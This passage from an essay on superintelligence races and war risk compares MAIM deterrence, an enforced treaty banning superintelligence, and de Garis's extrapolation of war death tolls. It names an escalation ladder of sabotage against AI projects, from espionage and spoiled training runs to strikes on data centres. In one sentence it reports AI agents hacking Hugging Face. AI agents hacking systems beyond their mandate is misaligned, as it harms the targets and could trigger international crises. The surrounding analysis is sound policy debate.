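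Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these two. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking the other over research that looks harmless, partly because an attack might not destroy the programme. They also think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

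The argument that superintelligence sounds like science fiction is weaker now that an American president has set up a "Super Intelligence Force". History gives more support to the argument that nuclear weapons deter war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back. No country has ever launched a full-scale preventive war against a nuclear power. This suggests that a small country without nuclear weapons would be in much more danger of attack for trying to build superintelligence than China or the United States would.

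A world war could start in a more ordinary way, over Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Historians might blame AI for such a war, but most of the people fighting it would think it was about Taiwan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think governments can prevent such a war by threatening one another's AI projects. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If a country tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and because every country knows this, none would try.

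The attackers would begin with the mildest methods:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what they are building.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders quietly spoil the training, so that the AI turns out worse than expected.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down the data centre's cooling or its power station.
4. Missiles hit the data centre.
5. The attackers threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

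A company can't easily avoid all this by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree to leave data centres unfortified, put them far from cities, and let rivals inspect them.

In the example, sabotage serves the same purpose as the verified limit, because terrified governments don't need to start a war now if they can be confident of stopping a rival's project later. This is an advantage over a simple race, and it requires no treaty.

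In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the deterrence theory into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. This makes the chance of all three about 25%. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they illustrate that deterrence needs several things to go right.

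The second claim is weak because AI development has no obvious line to cross. A nuclear launch is a single event, while a company can enlarge its data centre by a tenth every few weeks and never give its rivals a clear moment to act. Delaney replies that small acts of sabotage could show where a government's limits are. They might, but only if the victims recognised them as sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail without any interference, which helps hackers hide their attacks. But the better an attack is hidden, the less anyone learns from it, and deterrence works best when everybody knows who did what.

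A government might also blame a rival for something an AI did. If the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had instead hacked a Chinese state laboratory, the Chinese government might have mistaken the intrusion for the first step of an American attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes perhaps the most serious objection to MAIM. If companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and spies, governments will be able to threaten them only with missiles, and MAIM will become dangerously unstable. Companies probably will improve their computer security, because it has many other benefits, such as keeping powerful models away from terrorists. MAIM might therefore work best in its early years and fail when AI is most dangerous.

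### A treaty backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to agree that nobody may build superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes international monitoring of AI chips, with a threshold that could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. If a country refused to agree and began building superintelligence, the others would warn it. If it ignored the warnings, they would sabotage or bomb the data centre, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

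MAIM and the treaty could both lead to a missile strike on the same building. Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far and may keep developing its own AI in the meantime, whereas the treaty sets a rule that everyone knows in advance and must obey. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that enforcing a well-defined standard is less likely to look like aggression than a strike launched only out of fear. Governments could also start by imposing sanctions, cutting off the supply of chips or switching chips off remotely, and reserve military action for extreme cases.

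*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the usual objection that governments would not sign an agreement to hold back on superintelligence because each would do better by cheating. It compares the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds conditions in which a moratorium on superintelligence is in a country's own interest. These arguments depend on governments believing that the danger is serious, because a president who thinks superintelligence will be safe and will bring victory still has reason to race.

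Willing governments would also need to detect cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that no realistic promise between states is strong enough when their survival is at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties without verification "toothless" and argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a pause. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, which doesn't rely on good will.

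Brundage thinks inspectors could track the most advanced chips, because very few companies can make them and large data centres use so much power. It is harder to find out what a given chip is doing. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same results from fewer chips, so a limit that is safe today may be too high in five years. The inspectors would have to lower it repeatedly, and each reduction would give some government a reason to leave the treaty.

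The worst case is a nuclear power that refuses to sign the treaty. Bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war, while leaving them alone would defeat the treaty's purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the risk of war because they think superintelligence would kill everyone. Somebody who put the chance of that at 5% would probably choose differently. De Garis noticed much the same problem in 2001, when he imagined Japan rejecting a worldwide ban.

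The treaty is better if China and the United States both want it, because it removes the deadline for both. Sabotage is more likely, because it requires no agreement. Neither requires a Terran army, and a working treaty would give many Terrans most of what they want without a war.

### Three points on a graph

De Garis argues that any major war late this century will kill billions, whatever it is about. He extrapolates from the death tolls of earlier wars, which he puts at 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. By comparison, he says about 300 million people died for political reasons in the whole twentieth century.

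A straight line through those points, with 75 million for the Second World War, reaches only about 120 million deaths in 2085. His arithmetic does produce gigadeath, or billions of deaths, but only if the toll multiplies by the same factor in each period, as money does at compound interest. The best fit then doubles about every 22 years and reaches 5.5 billion in 2085. Using 50 million for the Second World War gives 3.1 billion, and using 100 million gives 8.2 billion.

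The result depends heavily on the first point. France alone probably lost about a million soldiers in the Napoleonic Wars, and historians usually put total deaths, including civilians, between 3.5 and 6 million. De Garis's figures for the world wars include civilians, so his Napoleonic figure should too. He also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of 1850 to 1864. By most estimates it killed at least 20 million people, as many as his figure for the First World War half a century later.

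The same method gives very different answers with these changes:

| Wars and tolls used | Projection for 2085 |
|---|---|
| De Garis's three wars | 5.5 billion deaths |
| The same, with 5 million Napoleonic deaths | 0.7 billion |
| De Garis's three wars plus the Taiping Rebellion, at 20 million | 4.2 billion |
| Both changes | 0.7 billion |
| De Garis's three wars, as a share of world population | 103% of humanity |
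| Both changes, as a share of world population | 12% of humanity, or about 1.3 billion |

Correcting one number from two centuries ago lowers the projected death toll by almost five billion. Adding the Taiping Rebellion changes the projection less, but it shows that a war could kill tens of millions of people, many of them from hunger and disease, before anyone had machine guns or aircraft.

Counting deaths as a share of population seems fairer, because there were only about a billion people in 1815 and the United Nations expects roughly ten billion in 2085. But it doesn't consistently lower the forecast. De Garis's own figures then give more deaths than the expected population, which is a good reason not to trust a curve extended 140 years past its last point. The corrected version still predicts gigadeath, with more than a billion people killed. The method's results range from 120 million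 deaths to more than the entire population, which is too wide a range to be much use as a forecast.

### Clauset's estimate

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset used far more data in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), which analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began about every two years. Small wars were common, and enormous ones were rare but not anomalous. Among the larger wars, those above a given death toll were only about three and a half times as common as those above ten times that toll.

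In a pattern like this, a run of bigger and bigger wars will sometimes occur by chance. Clauset found no convincing trend towards either larger or smaller wars. He also could not rule out that the relative peace since 1945 was luck, and he estimated that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to show otherwise. His results don't support the view that great wars are obsolete, or de Garis's expectation that each major war will be deadlier than the last.

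Clauset also estimated the typical wait for a war with a billion battle deaths at about 1,300 years, with a range from under 400 to over 11,000. The central estimate implies a roughly 4% chance of such a war by the end of this century.

Clauset's 4% figure isn't a forecast of an artilect war. He counted only soldiers killed in battle, while most of the dead in a gigadeath war would be civilians, and he left out civil wars. He also had to extend the pattern far beyond the largest war in his data, which killed fewer than 20 million soldiers. Above all, he assumes that future wars will resemble past ones, and de Garis argues that they won't.

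Nuclear weapons support the prediction of gigadeath better than the graph does. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Other scientists doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough. But if the death toll would be even half that estimate, a war that kills billions has been possible for decades, without late-century weapons or a dispute about artilects.

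### Who would start a war like that?

A higher death toll makes the first strike harder to justify. Suppose a war would kill half of humanity and have a 70% chance of preventing artilects. Among people now alive, it would save lives on average only if artilects, once built, had more than about a 59% chance of killing everyone. Most people who worry about superintelligence put the risk lower than that. A Terran who also counted future generations would consider war justified at a lower probability, but would have to count the risk that the war itself ended civilisation.

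For a quick purge that killed one person in a thousand, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.14%. So the Terrans are much more likely to attack if they expect a small war, as they wrongly do in de Garis's 2008 paper.

Fearon can also explain such a mistake. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and often can't reveal them without losing an advantage. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't have corrected the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. Governments will find AI even harder to judge than an army, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show how capable its AI is.

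A dispute over AI would most likely lead to gigadeath through a limited attack that escalates. A government might bomb one data centre, expecting a protest and a few months' delay, and start a nuclear war instead. Inspectors and a direct line between the two governments would do more to prevent that than persuading everyone to agree about artilects.
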